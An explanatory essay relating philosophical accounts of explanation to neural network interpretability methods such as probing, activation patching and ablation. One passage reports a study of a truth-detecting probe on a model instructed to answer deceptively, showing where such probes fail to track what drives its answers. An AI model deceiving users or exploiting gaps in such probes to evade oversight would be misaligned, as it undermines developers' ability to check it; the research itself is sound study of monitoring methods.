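# Interventionist, contrastive and mechanistic explanation in neural network interpretability

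## Neural networks, and what it is to explain one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers record the numbers a network computes, alter some of them, and conclude, for example, that one component causes the model to repeat a name or that a group of components implements addition. Such claims look like explanations. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s what an explanation is and how a statement can be true, detailed and well supported yet explain nothing. Three of their accounts, the interventionist, the contrastive and the mechanistic, are close to what interpretability researchers do. Whether the research meets the standards these accounts set matters in practice because AI developers hope to use it to check models whose answers they cannot simply trust.

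### How a transformer produces a word

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the resulting value to the next layer, as Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. These values are the network's activations. Training adjusts the weights over very many examples until the output is good. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

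A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. For example, GPT-4's vocabulary splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work roughly as follows.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Each later layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If x is the stream that enters an attention layer, and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the outputs of that layer's heads, the stream that leaves is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … A layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding the negative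 of that contribution.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, then adds information from them to the stream, mixed in those proportions. Ordinary feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and work on each position separately. A final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

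The example used throughout comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues it with "Mary". Choosing the name that occurs only once would give this answer, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the model does anything like that.

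To measure the behaviour, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Softmax makes the ratio of Mary's probability to John's equal to e raised to this difference, so zero means that the names are equally probable and a positive value favours "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, the mean difference was 3.56, which on a single sentence would make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases, but its mean probability was only 49%, since much of the rest went to continuations other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between Mary and John but does not capture what makes a name a suitable continuation in the first place.

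### Why the full arithmetic is not an explanation

A researcher could write down all of GPT-2 small's weights, more than a hundred million of them, and every multiplication and addition that leads from the prompt to "Mary". In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) granted that this is a complete description of a network, but observed that nobody they knew felt it let them grasp how the network works. They thought the description wasn't compact enough. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has such a list for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks trained on rich tasks might not have one either.

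Descriptions at this level can lead people into what Millière and Buckner, in their 2024 paper, call the re-description fallacy, which is to infer that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings can also be described in more basic terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, they apply the point to explanation. They argue that re-describing a language model as matrix multiplication cannot settle a dispute about its causal organisation, and that even a complete mathematical description would on its own be "useless" as an explanation of what the network does in a given context.

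In the example, the fallacy would be to treat "It only multiplies matrices" as an objection to the claim that GPT-2 small keeps track of which name occurs twice, since a system could do that by multiplying matrices. The statement doesn't support the claim either. The same weights give "John" when the names change places in the sentence, so the answer to "why Mary?" has to identify something about this case. The list doesn't do this, because it includes every head, whether or not that head could have behaved differently without affecting the answer. Still, "useless" may be a little strong. Anyone who has the full list can rerun the arithmetic with one number changed and see what happens, and in that sense it contains the materials for an explanation.

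Recent experiments show how much a reader can learn from such a list. Takehi and colleagues at MIT printed out the weights of small networks and asked GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, about them. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra named the game each of four networks had learned to play, without tools or a list of candidates, and that it identified exactly which heads copy earlier tokens in three small language models. Network size seems to matter when Astra has no tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

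Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, is more sceptical. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly found a pattern of signs in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to other output positions, Claude still found the grouping, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong, apparently because it had filled in the names from the usual CIFAR-10 order. These are mostly single runs with a different model from Astra, and they do not refute the MIT results. If a reading does succeed, the reader has a new and far shorter statement, for instance that certain heads copy earlier tokens. That statement is what might explain something, and the list of weights is evidence for it.

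### From laws to causes

The derivation of "Mary" from the weights and the prompt resembles what many philosophers once considered the ideal form of explanation. Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* treats as the start of the modern debate, requires a valid deductive argument from true premises to the thing being explained. At least one of the premises the argument needs must be a law of nature. An astronomer who derives the future position of Mars from Newton's laws and the present positions, velocities and masses explains it in this sense. On Hempel's view, the argument yields understanding because it shows that the outcome was to be expected.

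Two counterexamples did the most to discredit the view that explaining a fact means deriving it from general laws. When the sun is at angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. This follows from the law that light travels in straight lines, and the derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But the same law lets us derive the pole's height from its shadow just as rigorously, as h = s × tan θ, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. The second counterexample comes from Wesley Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones fails to become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't become pregnant.

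Salmon argued that explanations cite causes. The flagpole causes its shadow, not the reverse, and the pills don't cause the outcome they are cited to explain. Deriving "Mary" from the weights runs from cause to effect, so it avoids the flagpole problem. Its problem is closer to that of the pills, because a full list of weights mixes an unknown number of irrelevant premises with the ones that matter. Salmon describes irrelevant premises as "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

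Hempel's defenders replied, fairly, that "cite the causes" is not much help until someone says what causation is and which causes to cite. Each of the three accounts that concern interpretability can be read as an answer.

- **Interventionist:** X explains Y if some intervention on X, a change that can reach Y only through X, would change Y.
- **Contrastive:** an explanation answers the question "why P rather than Q?" by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q.
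- **Mechanistic:** an explanation describes the organised parts whose activities together produce the phenomenon.

James Woodward developed the interventionist account. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) cite Peter Lipton for contrastive explanation and argue that their field seeks mechanistic explanation. The accounts are not strict rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, borrows from Woodward's theory to say what the causal relations in a mechanism are.

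### What a component carries and what the model uses

A researcher studying one attention head of GPT-2 small might claim that its activations carry information about which name occurs twice. She might also claim that the head affects the output, so that changing its activations would change the logit difference, or that the head is part of how the model arrives at "Mary". Papers and summaries readily move from each of these claims to the next, but none follows from the one before.

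A head can affect the output without producing it. For example, a head might add the same vector to the residual stream on every sentence, whatever the names are. Later layers may have come to depend on that constant, a possibility Wang and colleagues raise about average activations in general. Setting the head to zero may well change the logit difference, even though the head played no part in selecting one name over the other.

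Researchers have studied the step from carrying information to affecting the output much more, because the most common way to look for information in a network is probing. A probe is a small separate classifier. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, stores the activations at some point, and trains the probe to predict a property of the input from them, such as whether the verb is in the past tense. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is decodable at that point. Probes can also do well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also train them on control tasks with randomly assigned labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes.

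Even a well-designed probe shows only that the probe can extract the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. In a transformer, the residual stream at the position of "Mary" very probably still carries the information that the token was "Mary" after the last attention layer. No attention head remains to move that information to the final position, where the next word is predicted, so the architecture alone prevents it from affecting the answer.

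Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed the same thing by controlling what the training task required. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was no help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of the encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% when the same encoder was trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Much of this information, though still of no use for the task, came from the pretrained word vectors the encoder started with. When the encoder started with random vectors instead and was trained on the ordinary task, accuracy fell to about 61%.

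Probes can also perform poorly on activations that affect a network's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid and compared probes with activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another. In the final layers, a probe could recover the total count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained objects, yet swapping those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same patches, but swapping the activations could change the answer from 1 to 2. A researcher who relied on probes would have looked in the wrong layers. The study used one small network and artificial images, and with three or four objects the swaps often failed to restore the full count.

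The gap between what can be decoded from a language model and what controls its output varies considerably. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly decodable in all four models it studied. The directions that encoded these relations also had a fair amount of control over the predicted words in two Llama models, but often had little in Qwen3 14B.

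Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe that distinguishes truth from falsehood using the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the logit difference between "True" and "False" is to each feature. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the gap between the first two groups was narrower, 12.2% against 8.5%, so the features that matter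 mainly to the probe also have some effect on the model's answers.

On 800 statements, removing 16 of the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model had been instructed to answer deceptively, and removing the features did not make it more accurate. The removals show that these features affect the output, but not how the model arrives at an answer when no features are removed.

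## The interventionist account of explanation

A storm often follows a fall in the barometer, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Someone who recorded the barometer and the weather for a year could predict storms quite well, much as a probe predicts a property from activations, but would still have no explanation of any storm. Correlations alone don't show whether the pressure or the barometer causes storms, because both are correlated with them.

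James Woodward's answer is to ask what would happen to storms if someone set the dial directly. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) describes an experimenter who uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, then nails the dial in that position. After enough repetitions, the correlation between readings and storms disappears, because the pressure no longer controls the reading. The dial therefore doesn't cause storms. If storms had still followed low readings set this way, the dial would have been a cause.

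### What counts as an intervention

Some ways of moving the dial would give the wrong answer. An experimenter who lowered the reading by lowering the air pressure of the whole region would get her storm. The account therefore depends on saying exactly which changes count, and Woodward's list of conditions varies a little from one publication to the next. Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, quotes the version in Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. In slightly simplified form, a variable I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if:

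1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch. When I takes certain values, X stops depending on its other causes and depends on I alone.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

An intervention on X happens when I takes a value that sets X in this way. In a drug trial, X is whether a patient takes the drug, Y is whether she recovers, and I is the experimenter's assignment of patients to groups. If the patients throw their pills away, the assignment doesn't affect whether they take the drug, so the first condition fails. If patients in the control group can buy the drug elsewhere, whether they take it still depends on their money and their doctors, so the second condition fails.

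The third condition excludes placebo effects, in which patients who learn that they are in the treatment group become more hopeful and may recover for that reason, whatever the drug does. The condition also excludes the experimenter who changes the region's pressure, since the pressure affects the storm without going through the dial. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the assignment affects another cause of recovery, the bacterium's death, but this does not violate the condition because the death lies on the path from the drug to the recovery.

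The fourth condition excludes a trial in which the treatment group was healthier from the start. It also excludes an experimenter who checks the pressure before deciding where to nail the dial. Her choice may be free, but storms will still follow her low readings. Earlier philosophers had tried to define causes as means by which a free agent could bring about effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses cases like this to argue that freedom is the wrong requirement. Woodward's conditions don't mention people, so a natural event with the right causal history also counts as an intervention.

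Woodward uses interventions to define a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while other interventions hold every remaining variable in V fixed. The last clause matters because effects can cancel. Suppose that Z = 2X and Y = 6X − 3Z. Raising X by one adds 6 to Y directly and subtracts 6 through Z, so Y does not change, and X is not a cause of Y in the sense of having a net effect. If Z is held fixed, however, raising X by one raises Y by 6. Geneticists meet a similar problem when inactivating one gene complex switches on a second. Knocking out the first alone leaves the trait unchanged, so they have to keep the second inactive to see what the first one does.

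### Pearl's do-notation and three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses mathematical notation to distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. In Pearl's causal models, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. An intervention on X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if an intervention sets X to x.

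Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The answers can differ widely between levels. To illustrate this with invented figures for the barometer, suppose that the pressure is low on 20% of days, the dial always follows the pressure, and a storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days.

- **Association:** how often does a storm come on days when the dial reads high? P(storm | high) = 5%.
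- **Intervention:** how often would a storm come if someone nailed the dial at high every day? P(storm | do(high)) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%, which is simply how often storms come anyway.
- **Counterfactual:** yesterday the dial read low and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had nailed the dial at high? It certainly would, because yesterday's pressure, and whatever else produced the storm, would have been the same.

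Data from one level are not, in general, enough to answer questions at the next. Two systems of equations can imply the same correlations among three variables even though changing the second would change the third in only one of them. Experimental data can likewise leave counterfactual questions unanswered. If half the patients recover in each arm of a perfect trial, the drug may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have cured some patients and prevented an equal number from recovering. To know its effect on a particular patient, one would need to observe that patient both with and without it.

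### What-if questions and invariance

So far this is a theory of causes. The step to explanation comes in Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. A textbook divides the wire into tiny segments, applies Coulomb's law to each and adds up the contributions. The result is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. This is a deduction from a law, as Hempel required. Woodward locates its explanatory power elsewhere, in the answers it gives to "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Double the charge density and the field doubles; double the distance and the field halves. The same method shows that if the charge sat on a sphere instead, doubling the distance would cut the field outside it to a quarter. It also shows that replacing copper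 with iron would make no difference. The derivation about John Jones and his birth control pills has no such answers to offer.

A generalisation can answer these questions only if it continues to hold when something makes the changes they describe. Woodward calls this property invariance. The change must set X to a value for which the generalisation predicts a different Y, and the prediction must come true. Holding under changes in the surroundings is not enough. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would still hold if the position of Mars or the leadership of China changed, but it would fail if someone put a penny in the pocket, because the penny would not turn into a dime.

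Invariance comes in degrees. A plant's height might depend on water and fertiliser by the formula height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error, which holds for modest changes in either but fails if someone drowns the plant or heats it to 1,000°C. On Woodward's view, the formula still explains the plant's height within the range where it holds, even if nobody can say exactly where that range ends. Hempel required an explanation to include a law, and this formula is not one. Woodward also denies that some genuine laws are explanatory. For example, the law that no material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it rules out a change, but does not describe how changing one thing would change another.

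### How explanations gain depth

One explanation can be better than another even if both pass the test. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue that an explanation is deeper if its generalisation holds over a wider range of interventions, because it can then be used to answer more what-if questions about the thing it explains. By Galileo's law, an object near the earth's surface falls h = 4.9t² metres in t seconds. We can use this to calculate how long a fall from 20 metres takes (about 2.0 seconds, ignoring air resistance) and how much longer a fall from 40 metres would take. Newton's laws replace the 4.9 with GM/2R², where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the planet's mass and radius, so we can also calculate that the 20-metre fall would take about 3.3 seconds on Mars. Newton's laws treat the planet's mass and radius as variables, whereas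 Galileo's law holds them fixed, and Hitchcock and Woodward consider this kind of change perhaps the most fundamental way for an explanation to gain depth.

An explanatory generalisation has to hold for the right values as well as for enough of them. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that it should hold at least for all values close to the actual one. They deny that an equation explains anything if it gives the correct falling time for ten selected heights and nonsense for every height in between. How a variable gets its value may also matter. A plant given a whole season's water on the last day will not grow tall, although it receives the same total as a plant watered every week. Hitchcock and Woodward think the total is too coarse a variable, and would replace it with a series of weekly amounts.

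Depth in this sense is different from covering more cases. If biologists find that the generalisations explaining a neural circuit in one kind of animal also hold in twenty others, they have learned something, but nothing more about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on. Many philosophers would count the wider application as an explanatory gain in itself, but Woodward does not.

Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have objected that, by this measure of depth, the most detailed description would always seem to explain best. A description of every molecule in a gas, for example, lets us answer more what-if questions than its temperature and pressure do. Woodward has since replied that fine detail can be left out when coarser variables make it irrelevant. Once we know the temperature and volume of a gas, knowing the positions of its molecules adds almost nothing to what we can infer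 about its pressure. That seems right for gases, but his reply adds to the original measure, under which answering more questions always makes an explanation deeper.

Michael Strevens makes removing detail part of explanation itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his kairetic account begins with a derivation of the event from the causal influences that fundamental physics describes. If a rock breaks a window, this derivation includes the rock's exact mass, speed and shape. Strevens then deletes each premise, or replaces it with a weaker one (such as a range of speeds instead of the exact speed), as long as the premises still entail that the window breaks. The explanation contains only what remains, because only that makes a difference to the breaking. Strevens thus tests a factor by removing it from the derivation and checking whether the outcome still follows, whereas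 Woodward tests it by changing it and observing the outcome.

Strevens has to limit this procedure, because otherwise it would end with "a rock hit the window, or a sonic boom did, or …", which also entails that the window broke. He requires the remaining causes to form a cohesive group from the standpoint of physics, but critics doubt that physics can supply such judgments. Ecologists apply the same equations to lions and zebras as to spiders and flies. These pairs have little in common physically, so under Strevens's requirement the equations do not explain deeply on their own, though ecologists seem content with them. Woodward asks only whether changing the number of predators would change the number of prey as the equations predict. Strevens has the clearer rule for when to leave detail out, but applying it requires knowledge of the underlying physics that users of high-level explanations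 rarely have.

### Three objections

The oldest complaint about Woodward's theory is that it is circular. To intervene on X is to cause X to change, so defining causation in terms of interventions uses the idea it is meant to define. Woodward accepts that he cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but he denies that the circle is vicious. To check that I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, one needs to know how I relates to X and to the other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y. The third condition says that I may affect Y only through X, which leaves open whether I affects Y at all. Woodward argues that if people had to know beforehand whether X causes Y, they could never learn anything from an experiment.

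Baumgartner accepts that the definitions are informative but argues that nobody could use them to discover a cause. To establish that I causes X, a researcher needs a further intervention on I, then another to establish that this one works, and so on without end. In practice, researchers stop the regress by relying on causal knowledge they already have, such as how hammers affect nails. Baumgartner thinks this is legitimate only if causation means something other than what Woodward's definition says. He recommends treating causation as a basic notion, as Pearl does, or defining it without interventions. In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) goes further and calls the definition viciously circular, but keeps part of it as a true theory of what interventions can teach us.

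Woodward's position has changed. In 2000 he wrote that for Y to change under an appropriate intervention on X "just is what it is for X to cause Y". His later paper *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism* presents the account as a contribution to method instead of a thesis about the metaphysics of causation. The objection is strongest against the earlier claim. Someone who wants to know whether a drug works, and who already knows a lot about pills and patients, can use the four conditions as a checklist without first settling what causation is.

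A second objection concerns causes that nobody can manipulate. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides by a separate route and so break the third condition. Woodward replies that the intervention does not have to be physically possible. It is enough that we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did. But he does require the change to make sense. We have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten, so "being a raven causes blackness" does not qualify, and a biologist should cite the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment. Pearl's do-operator is more permissive, since one can always write a new value into an equation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*,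 Alexander Reutlinger argues that setting values in something like this way does everything Woodward's conditions do.

Baumgartner raises a harder case, that of mental causation. Many philosophers hold that a mental state cannot change unless the brain state it depends on also changes. The brain state also causes bodily movement, so any intervention on the mental state would come with a change in another cause of the movement. This would violate the fourth condition, and it would follow that thoughts never cause actions. The argument applies to any high-level property that depends on lower-level ones in this way, so an interventionist who accepts high-level causes has to explain why the lower level should not count as a separate cause.

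The third objection is that the definitions presuppose a list of variables. If the list contains only the drug and recovery, the drug is a direct cause of recovery. If we add the death of the bacterium, the drug may become an indirect cause. Woodward can reply that the drug is a cause either way, and that the list determines only how finely we describe the path. But neither this reply nor the four conditions specifies which variables a researcher should put on the list.

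Neural networks are an unusually favourable case for this account. Woodward points out that a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so has to compare groups instead. A researcher can run a network on one sentence, run it again on the same sentence with a single activation overwritten, and compare the two outputs. Everything the change does not affect stays the same, so she can answer the counterfactual question about this case, which a clinical trial leaves open. Baumgartner's regress is also less worrying, because she knows from the program that overwriting the activation sets its value, and she knows every connection through which it can affect the output. She can ask as many what-if questions as she has computing time for. But rerunning the network does not give her a generalisation that answers them all at once, or guarantee that the activation she overwrote is a variable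 worth naming.

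## Activation patching as an intervention

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with the same component's activation on a different input. Any change in the output therefore comes from how that component's activation differs between the two inputs. Replacing the activation with arbitrary numbers might change the output merely by disrupting later layers, which would reveal little about what the activation normally does.

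Vig and colleagues were among the first to use activation patching on language models, in a 2020 study of gender bias. They took it from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to look for the layers where a model recalls facts. By the time *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared versions of the technique, papers tended to differ in how they altered the prompt and measured the result.

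### Three runs of the network

Patching needs two prompts. For the sentence about Mary and John, the clean prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher then makes three forward passes, each a complete run of the network from input to output:

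1. She runs the clean prompt and stores the activations.
2. She runs the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. She runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean one. The later layers compute their results from the altered value.

If the model favours "Mary" more in the third run than in the second, the component carries information that affects which name the model predicts. She can repeat the third run for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Her choice of corrupted prompt determines what she is testing, because patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

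To compare components, researchers usually put the logit difference on a scale set by the first two runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and 2 on the patched run. The recovery score is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Scores can fall outside this range. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, and copying the clean activation of such a head into the corrupted run might reduce the logit difference to −5, for a score of −0.125.

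A late head's clean activation already reflects what earlier heads did on the clean prompt, so an early head and a late one can both score highly for the same contribution. The heads' scores therefore don't have to add up to 1, and a head that scores 0.75 does not necessarily make three quarters of the total contribution.

### Denoising and noising

Researchers call this direction of patching denoising, because it puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, interpret denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. On this reading, an activation is sufficient if patching in its clean value brings back "Mary" in an otherwise corrupted run, and necessary if corrupting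 it destroys the answer in an otherwise clean run.

They illustrate the difference with an invented network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds every part of this mechanism, since corrupting either word, the head or the neuron destroys the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace".

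Restoring the neuron recovers the answer completely, even though the neuron does only the last step, because its stored value comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact. The neuron is therefore "sufficient" only in the sense that the later layers can produce the answer from that stored value. The result doesn't show that the neuron could have computed the value without the head.

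### Ablation and path patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it for a chosen alternative. As Millière and Buckner recount, early neural network researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually instead of collapsing. Current researchers choose their targets, but they still have to put something where the activation was:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
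- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resampling ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input, often a random one. Noising is the version in which the researcher chooses that input.

Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant that later layers depend on. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average instead, which keeps the constant and removes only the variation. But the average may be a value that the component never takes. For example, if the activations of two neurons are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre of the circle.

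An ablation may not even remove the signal it targets. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures how much of a signal each kind of ablation leaves. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, would remove the signal. Setting it to 0 overshoots the "false" value. On the true statement, this replaces a signal for "true" with an exaggerated signal for "false". On the false statement, it strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

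Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose,

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where v is the inserted value, m the midpoint, and Δ the activation on the other statement minus the activation on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the signal alone, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Zero ablation of this neuron gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but pairs of statements with a small contrast can receive large doses. Two researchers who both report ablating the same neuron may thus have made quite different changes.

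Every method so far lets the change spread to all later layers. In path patching, the researcher passes the altered activation to only one chosen component, and all the others receive the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and boosts or dampens it. Altering only the direct path from A to the output changes the result in the second arrangement but not in the first.

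### How the corruption and the measure affect the result

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, while other researchers replace a key word with a similar one. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of method can change the conclusion. When they looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of 48. With swapped words, the peak was a fifth to a half as high and hardly stood out.

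Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the network's mechanisms as well as removing information. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name to the output give that name an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. When the names were swapped, the heads behaved the same way with the names' roles exchanged. When noise was added, the heads divided their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda consider this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer swaps for sentences where a swap is possible.

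They also compared ways to measure the output. After a swap, the probability of the original correct name averaged only 0.03, so no patch could reduce the average by more than that. Patching one of the two heads that push against the correct name reduced it by 0.022, which was within the normal variation between heads, so the researchers would have missed that head if they had measured only probability. Measuring the logit difference revealed both heads.

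The same shift in logit difference also changes probability more when the two names are close to equally likely. If we consider only the two names, adding 2 to a logit difference of −4 raises the probability of "Mary" from 2% to 12%, while adding 2 to a logit difference of −1 raises it from 27% to 73%.

For these reasons Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but they point out that it can mislead. Because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, a patch that only damages the network can look like a recovery. In the example above, a patch that left the model unable to tell the names apart would raise the logit difference from −4 to 0 and score 0.5 without restoring anything. Looking at the two logits separately usually shows whether this has happened.

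### Patching and Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's definition of an intervention applies directly to activation patching. Let X be a head's output, Y the logit difference, and I the instruction that overwrites X with a stored value. The first condition holds because the instruction sets X, which the researcher can confirm by printing the new value. The second holds because the earlier layers no longer influence X. The third, that I affects Y only through X, holds because the instruction changes the rest of the network only by changing X.

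The fourth condition requires that I be independent of other causes of Y. On a single prompt, those other causes have fixed values, so I cannot be correlated with them. Over many prompts, the stored values vary with the names and the wording, but the researcher compares each patched run with an unpatched run on the same prompt, so these differences cancel out.

The problem arises when the researcher specifies what X is. She usually wants to conclude that the head passes on which name occurs twice, not just that a list of numbers affects the answer. The repeated name is "John", the second of the two names introduced, in the clean sentence, and "Mary", the first, in the corrupted one. If the head's output carries both the name and its position, one patch changes both. When X is the identity of the repeated name, the patch can then also affect Y through the position, so the third condition fails.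 Similarly, a trial of a pill containing two drugs can show that the pill works, but not which drug is responsible.

She can separate the two with another corrupted prompt. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name but changes its position, so a patch from this sentence transfers only the position. This rules out one alternative, but the head may also carry information she hasn't thought of. Patching only part of the head's output would be more precise, but she would have to know which part carries the name. A separate worry is that the patched network may be in a state that no real sentence would produce, which none of the four conditions rules out.

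### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose that heads A and B both signal "Mary" on the clean prompt and "John" on the corrupted one. The logit difference is 4 on the clean run and −4 on the corrupted run. The table gives the results of four patching experiments for three ways the network might combine the two signals.

| Experiment | Either head is enough | Needs both heads | Heads add up |
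|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, corrupt A only | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Clean run, corrupt A and B | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Corrupted run, restore A only | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, restore A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When either head A or head B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect because the other still supplies the signal. A researcher who noises one head at a time will therefore find that neither seems to matter, even though corrupting both reverses the answer. Denoising one head at a time would identify both heads in this case, but would identify neither if the network needed both. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend trying both noising and denoising.

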